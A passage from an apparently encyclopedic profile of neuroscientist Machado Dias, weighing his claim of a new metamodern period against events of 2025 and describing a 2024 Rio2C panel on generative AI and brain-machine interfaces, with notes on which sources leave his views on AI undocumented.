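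Events since 2023 cast doubt on the idea that scepticism is losing. In January 2025 Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris climate agreement for a second time. The next month Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became the US health secretary. Climate change has stayed on the agenda, however, and Brazil hosted the UN climate conference in November 2025. Dias did not say when the new period would prevail, so a few years of contrary events do not refute him, but they suggest that he announced the change too early or mistook the mood of artists and intellectuals for that of everyone else. He promised further columns on how metamodernity would affect the main areas of life, which would be the natural place for testable predictions.

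### AI and the Rio2C panel

On 5 June 2024 Machado Dias spoke at an hour-long session on AI in Rio de Janeiro. According to Rio2C's programme entry, *Brain and AI, Fatal Combination or Unique Revolution?* (2024), the panel's topic was how to enjoy the full potential of generative AI, which produces text and images, while reducing its harm to society. The topic description calls for "responsible and ethical development" and a "holistic approach", but does not mention the brain, despite the session's title. The description is the organiser's and is not evidence of Machado Dias's own views.

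The other speaker, Eilon Vaadia, founded the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences and directed it from 2009 to 2016. He works on brain-machine interfaces, devices that record the electrical activity of neurons and use it to infer what a person or animal intends to do. According to Rio2C, they can also detect the electrical pattern of a brain disease as it occurs and readjust it. This is close to the neurofeedback in Machado Dias's early papers, except that the device, rather than the person, can change the activity. The moderator was Jaqueline Weigel, a strategist who specialises in corporate foresight.

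The programme does not record what anyone said. Because two of the panellists were neuroscientists, the discussion may have covered implants, comparisons between brains and language models, or the effect of chatbots on users' thinking.

These sources therefore don't document his positions on the main public questions about AI, including whether machines can be intelligent or conscious, what AI will do to jobs and mental health, whether it could cause a catastrophe, and how Brazil should regulate it. The Museu do Amanhã profile lists some of these subjects among his fields but doesn't include his opinions on them. As a neuroscientist with a newspaper column and a radio role in these years, he has very probably addressed several of these questions. *Folha*'s archive and CBN's recordings are the places to look for his answers.
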